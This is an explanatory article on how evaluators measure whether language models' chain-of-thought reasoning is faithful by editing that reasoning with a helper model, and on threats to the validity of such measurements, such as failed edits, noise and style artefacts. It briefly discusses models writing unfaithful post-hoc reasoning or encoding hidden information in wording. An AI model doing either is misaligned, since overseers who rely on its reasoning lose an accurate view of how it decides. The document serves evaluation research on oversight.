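# Using one language model to edit another's reasoning in evaluations: threats to validity

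## How perturbation tests work and where a second model comes in

A perturbation test examines whether a language model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand. An evaluator lets the model reason and answer, changes the written reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes. Some changes are mechanical, such as deleting the last two sentences. Others require new prose, such as a sentence with an added arithmetic error or a paragraph reworded to keep its meaning. An evaluation may need thousands of these written changes, so evaluators usually have a second language model produce them. That model makes its own errors and has its own style, and an evaluator who overlooks these can mistake them for properties of the model under test.

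### Terms

The *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Models often answer hard questions better when they write one, and people who oversee models would like to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. It is such a record only if it is faithful, where *faithfulness* is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. For example, a model might choose option B based only on the wording of the question, then write a sound but unfaithful argument for B.

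Evaluators have no agreed way to identify that process from a model's internal computations, so they look for indirect evidence. One family of tests changes the question without editing the reasoning. In 2025, for example, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint when the model had used it.

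Perturbation tests edit a model's chain of thought and measure *sensitivity*, which is how often, or how much, the answer changes as a result. Sensitivity is evidence about faithfulness but is not the same thing, though papers often use "faithfulness" for both. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures as faithfulness. One records whether the model's preferred answer flips, and the others record how far the probability of the original answer falls, in absolute or logarithmic terms. A count of flips misses a fall from 0.99 to 0.60, because the preferred answer stays the same.

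The *target* is the model under test. The evaluator edits its reasoning and observes its answer. The *helper* writes the edit and may be another model or a second copy of the target. The *judge* scores the outcome or checks the edit, and can often be a short script. Resck and colleagues tested four models of four to eight billion parameters. Their helper was a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and a script measured how much of each text it had changed. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for part of the judging, to rate from one to five how well two chains of thought agreed in meaning.

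Evaluators commonly give the target edited reasoning through *prefill*, which is text placed at the start of the target's output that the target then continues as if it had written it. A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, and an evaluator with the right access can write the opening of the model's own turn. The format doesn't mark the inserted text as someone else's. Prefill is also useful for the helper. Resck and colleagues opened the helper's turn with a stock phrase announcing the rewritten text, which leaves the helper less room to add a preamble.

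After the edit, the evaluator can either have the target write the rest of its reasoning from that point, which is called *regeneration*, or make it answer immediately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of why this choice matters. In one step of a chain, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. In the edited step, she buys 7 more and has 12. A target that regenerates may continue with 12, point out that the number in the problem was 3 and return to 8, or continue with 8 without mentioning the 7.

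Without regeneration, the sentences that followed the original step stay in place, and one of them may still contain the 8, which the target can copy. Regeneration removes those sentences but takes more computation. It also adds randomness if the target samples its words at random, because two continuations from the same starting point can end in different answers. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) uses both variants on translation. One intervention deletes a faulty passage and asks the model to translate using the remaining reasoning. Another has the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning after the deletion, before it translates.

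### The four tests of 2023

The method in its present form goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Each of its tests targets one of three ways a chain of thought could mislead. The reasoning could be post-hoc, written after the answer was already certain. It could help only because more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. Or it could hold information encoded in word choice or punctuation that a human reader would not notice.

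| Test | Edit to the chain | Writer of the edit | Regeneration | Outcome | Evidence against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut after a given sentence | Script | No | Agreement with the original answer | Answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | One sentence replaced by a wrong version | Pretrained model | Yes | Agreement with the original answer | Answer stays the same |
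| Paraphrasing | Opening sentences reworded | Copy of the target | Yes | Accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| Filler tokens | Whole chain replaced by dots | Script | No | Accuracy | Accuracy rises as dots are added |

The target was a 175-billion-parameter model Anthropic had trained as a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that rewards the responses people prefer. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight existing test sets, including algebra problems (AQuA), school science (ARC, in an easy and a challenging version), logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination (LogiQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each question, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought and split them into sentences, which served as the steps. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. The researchers then added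 a new turn asking for the single most likely answer, and prefilled the model's reply up to the point where an option's letter had to come, so that they could read off the probability of each option.

**Early answering** doesn't need a second model. A script cuts the chain after each sentence, starting from an empty chain, and the target answers from what is left. If the target gives the same answer with one sentence as with six, the other five probably did little to produce it. The test compares each answer with the target's original answer, whether or not that was correct. Some later work, such as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), keeps only the questions the model got right, to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. Sensitivity rates measured with this filter cover a different set of questions from rates measured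 without it.

The **adding mistakes** test uses a second model, the helper, to edit the target's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used a pretrained model without RLHF, trained only to continue text. They showed it the question, the answer options and one sentence of the chain, and used worked examples to prompt it for a version of that sentence with at least one mistake. The examples vary in what they change. In one, a runner's 32 laps become 30, a walker's 12 become 10, and the difference between them goes from 20 to 15, so a single "mistake" contains two changed facts and a false subtraction. Another changes what a sentence says about legal work done for free. The target then received its own reasoning up to that point, followed by the faulty sentence, and regenerated the rest. A changed answer suggests that the target was using its reasoning.

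Multiple-choice options can hide a target's sensitivity to an inserted mistake, as an example from Lanham and colleagues illustrates. The question states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and it asks what percentage of everyone has at least four. The target's original chain reaches 7.2%, which is one of the options. The helper changed 24% to 20%. The target then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues observe that the target often takes the nearest option in such cases, and they cite this one as an example, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the target had picked the nearest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded that the chain made no difference, even though the target had carried the mistake through its arithmetic.

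The researchers reviewed the helper's output and judged that it produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not contain one. An edit without a real error gives the target no reason to change its answer, and the score then understates how much the target depends on its reasoning.

**Paraphrasing** has the opposite logic. The helper rewords the opening sentences of the chain, and the target regenerates the rest. If the original wording or punctuation carried hidden information, rewording should destroy it and lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues say they used the 175-billion-parameter assistant for every role except writing mistakes, so the paraphraser was a second copy of the target. They did not show it the question, because it might then have improved the reasoning and masked the effect of losing encoded information. They also avoided paraphrasing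 whole chains, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a reworded statement of the answer trivially produces the same answer.

Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed close to the original on almost all tasks. Accuracy can hold steady even when some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the researchers also counted how often the answer stayed the same. They compared this with how often two independently sampled chains give the same answer. Agreement mostly rose smoothly as the helper reworded more of the chain. If an encoded message had mattered, rewording only part of the chain should have broken it, and agreement should have stayed flat or dropped.

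The filler-token test replaces the entire chain with dots, from none up to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. It checks whether the benefit of reasoning could come from the additional computation alone. The dots did not raise accuracy. With many dots, accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and another science dataset, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that such text may be unlike the model's training data. So even an edit with no content can change a score because the text is unusual.

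A changed answer is therefore a good sign after an inserted mistake and a bad sign after a paraphrase, but only if the inserted mistake is really a mistake and the paraphrase preserves the meaning. When Resck and colleagues reused the tests, their paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases and their inserted mistakes in 8%. Under the 2023 interpretation, the 16% would suggest that the wording contained hidden information. The researchers rejected that interpretation because their helper model had altered much of each chain despite instructions to preserve the meaning, and they counted paraphrasing as a second way of corrupting the reasoning.

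Their procedure also allows another explanation. After a paraphrase, the target regenerated the last quarter of its chain. After a mistake, which they made by swapping one word for its opposite, the target did not regenerate the later steps, so it could still rely on them. Both tests keep their 2023 names, but "adding mistakes" without regeneration is a different and probably milder test.

### The area over the curve

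To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues condensed early answering and adding mistakes into one number each, the *area over the curve* (AOC). For early answering, take all chains with the same number of sentences and plot the share of answers that match the original against the share of the chain that the target was given. The area between this curve and the line at 100% is the score for chains of that length. The score for the task is the average over all lengths, weighted by how common each length is:

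AOC = Σₙ wₙ · Aₙ

where wₙ is the fraction of chains with n sentences and Aₙ is the area for those chains. For inserted mistakes the horizontal axis is the share of the chain that comes before the mistake.

Suppose that with four-sentence chains, the target's answer matches the original 40% of the time when it sees no reasoning, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time after one, two and three sentences, and 100% of the time with the full chain. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area over the curve of 0.35, which means that about 35% of answers differ from the original, averaged over the possible cutoff points. If the target's answer never depended on the chain, the curve would be flat at 100% and the area would be 0.

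AQuA, the algebra set, scored highest, at 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for adding mistakes. ARC Easy scored lowest, at 0.02 and 0.07. The model's accuracy helps explain the gap. Reasoning raised it from 28% to 43% on AQuA, but on ARC Easy the model got 96% with or without reasoning, so there was little need for a chain of thought.

The usefulness of reasoning does not fully explain the scores. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, but the scores were the second highest, at 0.26 for early answering and 0.31 for mistakes. The model was following its reasoning without gaining much from it. Every task also scored higher for mistakes than for early answering. Part of that difference may arise because only the mistakes test had the target sample new reasoning, which sometimes leads to a different answer by chance.

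Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model relies on its chain when it cannot do the task without one, and other results fit this idea. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Resck and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. A one-word mistake changed 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, where models have far less knowledge to recall. However, only about a third of the Yoruba runs produced a usable chain and answer. A sensitivity score therefore applies only to the model and questions tested. The AOC figures describe a 2023 assistant that wrote four-sentence chains, so they do not show how much a 2026 model depends on its reasoning.

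The researchers acknowledged that they had no separate access to the model's internal process, so they had no ground truth for checking whether a chain that passed the tests was faithful. For the same reason, they could not say how much weight each test deserved relative to the others. They presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

### Reuse, then and now

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, used two of the tests in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* to find out whether a model depends more on its reasoning when it breaks a question into subquestions. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two alternatives. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without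 seeing the original question.

For the mistakes test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted the same language model, in a different context, to corrupt one step, and did this for three randomly chosen steps per chain. The target then regenerated everything after the corrupted step. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for ordinary chains, 28.7% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% for factored decomposition. On the truncation test, which used an area score like the one above but on a scale of 0 to 100, the three methods scored 10.8, 11.7 and 20.5. Chain-of-thought decomposition therefore looks three times as sensitive as an ordinary chain on the mistakes test but barely more sensitive on the truncation test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so the disagreement between the tests remains unresolved.

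In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the tests to new settings. Mousavi and colleagues applied all four to models that answer questions about sound recordings, using an external model to write the paraphrases and mistakes, and Resck and colleagues applied them in eight languages. Developers also use a variant of the paraphrase test before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a paraphraser based on the older Claude Sonnet 4 reworded the reasoning in mathematical transcripts. A version of the model trained on the reworded text did about as well on competition problems as one trained on the originals.

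### Where the measurement can go wrong

It can be hard to interpret whether an edit changed the target's answer. A target may keep its answer because it ignored an inserted mistake or because it corrected it, and a target that regenerates can change its answer by chance. The inserted mistake must also be a real one of the intended size. In Resck and colleagues' experiments, only 49% to 67% of the mistake edits, depending on the language, were the single substitution the prompt asked for. The *helper validity rate* is the share of edits that do what was intended and nothing else.

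Paraphrasing risks *semantic drift*, a change of meaning in an edit meant to preserve it. The example paraphrase that Lanham and colleagues printed, for instance, loses the original's conclusion. A paraphraser can also change too little. Anthropic revised its paraphrasing prompt for the Opus 4.6 test, and the new paraphraser copied large chunks of the original less often than an earlier one had. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning exactly may still produce a *style artefact*, an effect on the target model caused by tone, hedging, length or format. Truncation doesn't need a helper model, but its result depends on where the answer appears in the chain.

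Next, the evaluator has to choose which model writes the edits. A copy of the target is more likely to write *on-policy* text, which the target could plausibly have produced at that point. Another model may write *off-policy* text, which the target would not have produced there. The target may then react more to the presence of an edit than to its content. A *sham edit*, which goes through the same process but is meant to change nothing relevant, helps separate these two effects. Lanham and colleagues left open whether the final score tracks faithfulness at all, and testing that requires benchmarks where the faithfulness of the reasoning is already known.

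## What a changed answer can and cannot show

An evaluator wants to know how one intended change in the content of a chain of thought affects the target's answer, but an edit usually changes other things too. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives an example from an existing dataset. A model reasoning about sandals in snow had written that snow is cold and can be slippery. The helper, GPT-4o-mini, changed this to say that snow is warm and "very sticky", but left the next sentence, which said that sandals in snow leave the feet cold and wet. If the target changes its answer, the evaluator can't tell whether the warmth or the stickiness was responsible. If the target keeps its answer, it may have relied on the unedited sentence.

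### Changing words to change one meaning

Social scientists who run experiments with text have the same difficulty. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that nearly all such work depends on a latent representation, a feature that researchers must infer from the words. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes the problem for a single reader, who infers both the feature of interest and the document's other attributes from its words. Both can affect the reader's response. The researcher wants to measure the effect of changing the feature while holding the other attributes fixed, but can only change the words. In a perturbation test, the reader is the target and the feature might be whether a step is correct.

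Philosophers of causation call an intervention *fat-hand* if it affects the outcome by some route other than the variable it was meant to change. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the intervention also changes a third variable that affects the outcome, and researchers can allow for that variable if they have measured it. For example, if inserted mistakes make sentences longer, an evaluator can compare edits that add the same number of words. In the second, the intervention acts on the outcome directly, which Scheines considers fatal to causal inference. An evaluator is in much the same position if the helper's phrasing has an oddity that nobody has thought to measure.

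A text can also change what its reader believes about matters it doesn't mention. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) discuss surveys that tell respondents whether a hypothetical country is a democracy, then ask if they would support attacking it. The word "democracy" also affects where respondents think the country is, so a difference in their answers may have little to do with its government. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not solve the problem. Specifying background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, which check whether the text changed beliefs it should not have affected. A false step in a chain of thought might similarly make the target model less likely to accept the correct steps around it. An evaluator could check for this by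 asking the target about one of those steps.

Different helpers also produce different versions of the same edit. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation performed by several surgeons. If the surgeon affects the outcome, "the effect of surgery" has no single value. Researchers can estimate a separate effect for each surgeon, or an average that depends on how many patients each one treats. The average is often more useful in medicine, because the best surgeon cannot operate on everyone. By contrast, an evaluator can have one helper write every edit and report the result as sensitivity to that helper's mistakes. But the helper may still edit one target's reasoning better than another's.

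Helpers often change more than intended. When the procedure in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) removes a step from a chain, it also adjusts the neighbouring sentences so that the text reads smoothly. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when the prompt asks it to change only one other attribute. Unfamiliar authorship can hide the effect of the intended change. In the experiments in *Thought Branches* (2025), models often ignored or quickly overwrote inserted sentences that they would not have written themselves. Answers copied from later steps and random variation in regeneration also affect the observed change. The edit itself may fail, for instance because the statement meant to be a mistake is still true.

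### Correcting for failed mistakes

An evaluator can correct for failed edits with a short formula. Let *h* be the helper validity rate, *s* the rate at which valid edits change the answer (the true sensitivity), and *f* the rate at which the answer changes when the edit has failed. Every edit is either valid or failed, so the observed change rate is a weighted average of *s* and *f*:

observed = h·s + (1 − h)·f

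Rearranging gives the true sensitivity:

s = (observed − (1 − h)·f) / h

Suppose two targets have the same sensitivity, s = 0.40, and the same change rate after failed edits, f = 0.05. The helper writes a valid mistake 90% of the time for the first target and 60% of the time for the second. The observed rates are then:

- first target: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365
- second target: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26

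The correction gives 0.40 for both targets, so the gap between these scores comes entirely from the helper. An evaluator who compared the uncorrected scores would wrongly conclude that the first target depends more on its reasoning. *h* could differ in this way if the second target writes steps that are more technical and harder to corrupt, or if each target has a copy of itself as helper and the second is the weaker model.

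The evaluator has to estimate *h*, usually by checking a sample of edits. If 60 of 100 sampled edits for the second target are valid, the 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, so the corrected sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.47. If the evaluator has only a lower bound on *h*, such as the 80% that Lanham and colleagues estimated for their helper, an observed rate of 0.365 would mean a sensitivity between 0.365 and 0.44.

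The correction resembles a standard one in experiments where some participants don't take up the treatment. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of giving people a text, whether or not it changes the belief in question, from the effect among people whose belief it does change. The observed change rate corresponds to the first and *s* to the second. In the standard correction, researchers subtract the untreated group's rate from the treated group's and divide by the share who took up the treatment. If unedited chains also change their answers 5% of the time, this gives (0.365 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.35 for the first target and (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.6 = 0.35 for the second, which is the amount by which the sensitivity exceeds that 5%.

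This version depends on the *exclusion restriction*, which here means that an edit can affect the answer only through the intended change. If every edit also introduces an unusual tone, and the tone changes some answers, dividing by *h* won't remove that effect. The correction accounts for edits that fall short of the intended change, but the evaluator needs other controls for edits that also change something else.

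The value of *h* also depends on which edits count as valid. Le and colleagues rated edits from 0, where the reasoning is effectively unchanged, to 3, where the edit clearly shifts support to another of the listed answers. They rated 16 sets of edited chains, covering four models and four collections of questions, in which GPT-4o-mini had written one mistaken step per chain. In every set, more than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, too weak to justify a new answer. For most of the models, fewer than 10% scored 3. An evaluator who accepts scores of 2 and 3 would therefore put *h* below 0.5, and one who accepts only 3 would usually put it below 0.1.

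At such low values the correction becomes unstable, so improving the edits would help more than refining the formula. When 8% of answers change and *h* is 0.1, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.35 if *f* is 0.05, and 0.44 if *f* is 0.04.

The ratings came from another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which saw the question and the original reasoning. On 96 edited chains, its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.89, while a common automatic measure of difference in meaning, the cosine distance between numerical representations of the two texts, correlated at about −0.06. Le and colleagues point out that calling bacon a vegetable changes the meaning a lot but makes no difference if the question doesn't depend on what bacon is. Checking validity therefore requires the question as well as the two versions of the sentence.

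### Why bad paraphrases raise the score

The same formula works for paraphrases, with *h* as the share that preserve the meaning, *s* as the sensitivity to wording alone and *f* as the change rate when the paraphrase loses content. Here *f* is usually larger than *s*, so failed edits push the score up. Suppose that wording alone changes 3% of answers, that 15% of paraphrases lose content, and that half of those change the answer:

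observed = 0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.50 ≈ 0.10

The observed rate of changed answers is more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the changes come from bad paraphrases. A weak helper can therefore make a target seem unfaithful in both tests, because it lowers the rate after inserted mistakes and raises it after paraphrases.

The paraphrase correction depends heavily on *f*, the share of bad paraphrases that change the answer. If the evaluator estimated *f* at 40% instead of 50%, the corrected sensitivity would be 0.048. At 60% it would be 0.012, and at 70% it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible and would mean that one of the inputs was wrong. A sample of 100 paraphrases would contain only about 15 bad ones from which to estimate *f*, so the evaluator may have to look for more.

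### When failures depend on the question

Both corrections assume that edit failures are unrelated to question difficulty and to anything else that affects how much the target relies on its reasoning. This assumption can easily be wrong. For example, a helper may struggle to write a convincing mistake in a hard proof, where the target may also rely most on its reasoning.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with *s* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.9, and half are hard, with *s* = 0.70 and *h* = 0.5. The average sensitivity is 0.40. If *f* = 0.05 for both groups, 23.5% of answers change. The average *h* is 0.7, so the formula gives (0.235 − 0.3 × 0.05) / 0.7 = 0.31. This underestimates the average sensitivity because most of the valid edits are on easy questions, where sensitivity is lower. The formula would overestimate it if edits failed more often on easy questions. Applying the formula to each group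 separately gives the correct values, 0.10 and 0.70. Evaluators should therefore check enough edits to estimate *h* by difficulty, subject or length of reasoning.

Discarding the failed edits doesn't solve this problem, because the questions that remain may differ from those that drop out. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) give a clear example in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, though they edited the premises of logic puzzles rather than written reasoning. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The researchers changed one statement to make the other category correct and verified the new answer with a search algorithm, so every edit they kept was valid. But they could edit only 405 of the 500 puzzles this way, because the other 95 had a second route to the original answer. The edits succeeded for 66.8% of puzzles with three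 reasoning steps and 100% of those with six, so the edited set contains a larger share of long puzzles than the original.

### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the rate at which answers change without any edit. To measure it, the evaluator cuts the original reasoning where the edit would have gone, has the target model regenerate the rest from the unedited text before the cut, and counts how many answers differ from the original. The cut points and sampling settings must match those of the edited runs, because a model that regenerates five steps has more chances to diverge than one that regenerates only the last.

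If 20% of a target model's answers change after an edit and 15% change without one, the edit accounts for roughly five percentage points. If the noise floor, the share of answers that change without an edit, were 2%, the edit would account for roughly 18 points. Two targets can therefore have the same raw score but quite different sensitivities to the edit.

Evaluators can remove sampling noise by always taking the target's most probable next word, or by comparing the probabilities of the options, but small changes in wording can still change the answer. *perturber* (2026) edited questions but not their answer options, and recorded which option each model ranked highest. A separate model had judged the original and edited questions equivalent in meaning. One type of edit, "confusable words", changed around fifty of each model's answers but had almost no net effect on accuracy, because about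 as many answers went from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong. Evaluators therefore also need a control that includes rewording.

### Sham edits

A sham edit, which rewords a sentence without making the intended change, serves as a control if the same helper model handles the same sentence under similar instructions. The evaluator can then compare how often the answer changes after regeneration with no edit, after sham edits, and after real edits. The no-edit rate is the noise floor. The sham rate minus the no-edit rate estimates the effect of rewriting, including style and unfamiliar authorship. The real-edit rate minus the sham rate estimates the effect of the intended change.

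*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (September 2026) includes a sham edit, though for images rather than written reasoning. An image-editing model removed one object from each picture, and the researchers tested whether models that answer questions about pictures then changed their answers. Because the editing model might also have left small visual flaws that affected the answers, the researchers ran the same pictures through it with an instruction to preserve the content, a control they call a *no-op*. They compared the two conditions on 500 examples with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither.

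| Order of output | Answers changed after no-op | Answers changed after object removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning, then answer | 8.0% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

After subtracting the no-op rate, the model appears equally sensitive to missing objects whether or not it reasons first. The object-removal figures alone make it seem about one and a half times as sensitive when it reasons first. The researchers describe the no-op shifts as much smaller than those from object removal, but the no-op rate was more than half the removal rate when the model reasoned first. The no-op rate may also include some random variation between runs, which rerunning the model on the unedited picture would measure.

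The same researchers checked 141 examples by hand and found both the edit and its description correct in 124 (87.9%). If *h* is 87.9% and *f* is the no-op rate, the formula raises the 9.4% to about 10.2% and the 13.8% to about 14.6%. These figures are rough because the hand-checked examples were not the same 500. Correcting for failed edits moves the result by less than one percentage point, while the no-op control accounts for 3.6 to 8 points.

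A sham edit is useful only if it resembles the real edit in everything except the intended change. Reber and colleagues did this by rewriting twice. They wanted to measure how a single attribute of a response affects its score from a reward model, which developers use to train other models. They had GPT-4o change the attribute and then change it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites therefore had GPT-4o's formatting and corrected spelling.

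Researchers tested the method by estimating how much a film review's first letter affected its score, an effect that should be close to zero. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, then −5.6 after a rewrite changed the opening to a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute the two-point gain to the consonant, although it came from the corrected spelling. Across the dataset, this bias grew as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from comparing the two rewrites stayed near zero.

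For an inserted mistake, the helper would write the false step and then correct it in a second pass, and the target would receive each version. Reber and colleagues' proof that the method is unbiased relies on the assumptions that the helper's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effects add to the effect of the attribute. Either assumption could fail in a chain of thought. A helper might hedge more when it writes something false, and a target might be more likely to catch a mistake in unfamiliar prose.

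In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) limit style differences in another way, by having one model write both a normal and a faulty continuation of the same opening steps. In one example, the normal continuation finds that a triangle's side is √51, and the faulty one confuses two sides and gets 10. Using one model for both removes much of the difference in style, though the instruction to make an error could still affect the tone. Their score records which continuation the model judges to follow better from the opening, so it measures the model's judgement of the reasoning and not whether its own answer depends on that reasoning.

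### Matched edits

An evaluator can also pair each edit that should change the answer with a similar one that should not. In an arithmetic problem about buying apples, one edit might change the number of apples and the other their colour. If both change the answer equally often, the target is probably reacting to the editing. If only the first does, the content of the edit is the more likely cause. A question-only control, in which the target answers without any reasoning, shows how often it would reach the same answer anyway.

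Jin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to reason in its internal numerical states instead of in text, so there was no written reasoning to edit. They made matched edits to the premises of 345 of their puzzles. Late in training, the model answered 96.81% of the puzzles correctly after an edit that preserved the answer and 20.87% after an edit that changed it. At the fifteenth of 50 passes through the training data, the figures were 79.42% and 62.61%.

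The 96.81% score shows that edited text doesn't confuse the model in general, but not that the model takes the edits into account. As Jin and colleagues note, a model that ignored the edits would also do well when the answer stays the same. The low score on answer-changing edits suggests that the model did largely ignore them. At the same point in training, the model gave the original answer both before and after the edit for 326 of the full set of 405 puzzles, and switched from the old correct answer to the new one for 65.

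## Inserting errors that are real errors

To insert an error into a chain of thought, an evaluator chooses a step, gets a wrong version of it from a helper model or a script, and checks that version. The evaluator then replaces the original step with the wrong one, and the target model either regenerates the rest of its reasoning or answers immediately. The edit tests reliance on the reasoning only if the new step is false in a way that matters to the answer. The step must also be believable enough that a target relying on its reasoning would continue from it.

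Suppose a shop receives 6 boxes of 24 light bulbs. Nine bulbs are broken, and the shop sells the rest for 2 dollars each. Asked how much money the shop takes, the target reasons that 6 × 24 = 144 bulbs, that 144 − 9 = 135 of them work, and that 135 × 2 = 270 dollars. A helper might edit the first step in any of these ways:

| Edit | First step after the edit | Answer if the target follows it | Usual effect on the sensitivity score |
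|---|---|---|---|
| Valid error | 6 × 24 = 124 bulbs | 230 dollars | No bias |
| No error | 24 × 6 = 144 bulbs | 270 dollars | Too low |
| Inert error | 6 × 24 = 144 bulbs, or 11 dozen | 270 dollars | Too low |
| Blatant error | 6 × 24 = 7 bulbs | −4 dollars | Too low |
| Announced error | Miscalculating, 6 × 24 = 124 bulbs | 230 dollars | Too low |
| Error with other changes | 6 × 24 = 124 bulbs, which sell for 3 dollars each | 345 dollars | Too high |

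The valid error comes from forgetting to carry the 2. A target that relies on this step subtracts 9 from 124 and answers 230 dollars. The inert error is also false, because 144 is 12 dozen, but no later step uses dozens. Even a target that depends on every line of its reasoning will therefore answer 270 dollars, and the test will wrongly count this as evidence that the target ignores its reasoning.

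After the blatant error, the target has to subtract 9 broken bulbs from a stock of 7. It will probably notice the problem and go back to the question. The test again records an unchanged answer, even though the target read the step and rejected it. The target is likely to make the same correction when the wording of a step points out the mistake.

Additional changes usually raise the score because each one can change the answer by itself. For example, the new price changes the answer even if the target corrects the multiplication. But an additional change can lower the score if, for instance, the helper leaves the correct total in the sentence. Blatant errors can occasionally raise the score by confusing the target into giving an unrelated answer. Evaluators can catch some of these cases by working out in advance which wrong answer each error leads to, then counting both how often the target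 gives that answer and how often its answer changes.

### Choosing the step

The step chosen for editing should be correct, or the edit replaces one mistake with another. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) built a test for judges of reasoning from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels on each step. They kept 450 solutions of at least five steps, all labelled correct, and had a helper rewrite one step in each. The rewritten step was between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so that a judge could not find the error just by checking the first or last step.

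The position of an error strongly affects how much it lowers accuracy. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into correct solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and had Qwen2.5-7B resume from each error. In four-step solutions, a slightly altered number lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points in the second step, 30 in the third and 52 in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes committed to its reasoning and loses the ability to correct late errors. However, a late error leaves fewer steps to notice it, and the last step often states the answer, which the target can copy. Whatever the cause, evaluators who compare targets need to place errors at similar points in their chains.

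A script can only edit steps that contain something it was written to change. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo used only solutions that reached the correct answer and allowed all four of their scripted edits. A helper model can edit almost any step, though some may be much harder for it to corrupt than others.

### Writing the wrong version

A script is often enough to insert arithmetic errors. Zhang and colleagues created numeric errors by adding or subtracting a small constant, and symbolic errors by replacing an operator with its inverse, such as plus with minus. Taşaltı and colleagues slightly altered a number from the middle of the solution by shifting it by one or two, swapping two digits or changing one digit. They skipped numbers that appeared in the question or the answer. Anyone can reproduce such edits exactly, and the edits don't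 introduce a second model's tone or hedging.

But a script changes numbers without accounting for how they are used. It might change 144 bulbs to 146 and leave "135 of them work" in the next sentence. A target that answers immediately can then continue from the 135, unaffected by the error. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check by hand whether their altered numbers carried into later steps. Changing operators causes a similar problem. If a script turns 6 × 24 = 144 into 6 ÷ 24 = 144 without recalculating the result, the equation is obviously false, but the target can still copy the correct number.

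*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* deletes everything after the corrupted step so that no later correct steps remain. Scripted errors have to be specific to the task, and the paper uses wrong nesting depths for bracket matching, swapped entities for logic puzzles and false arithmetic for word problems. There is rarely such a simple rule for corrupting reasoning about a legal dispute or a medical diagnosis, so the evaluator needs a helper model to write the error.

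The helper's prompt can prevent some failures. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tests models on multiple-choice questions about images. Its helper prompt requires exactly one mistake about the question's main subject, with the original wording otherwise unchanged, and lists changes to unrelated elements as errors to avoid. The helper also receives the options and the correct answer, so it can write a mistake that supports a wrong option. This avoids the problem in Lanham and colleagues' television example, where the faulty calculation led to a number that was not an option.

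### Plausible errors that lead nowhere

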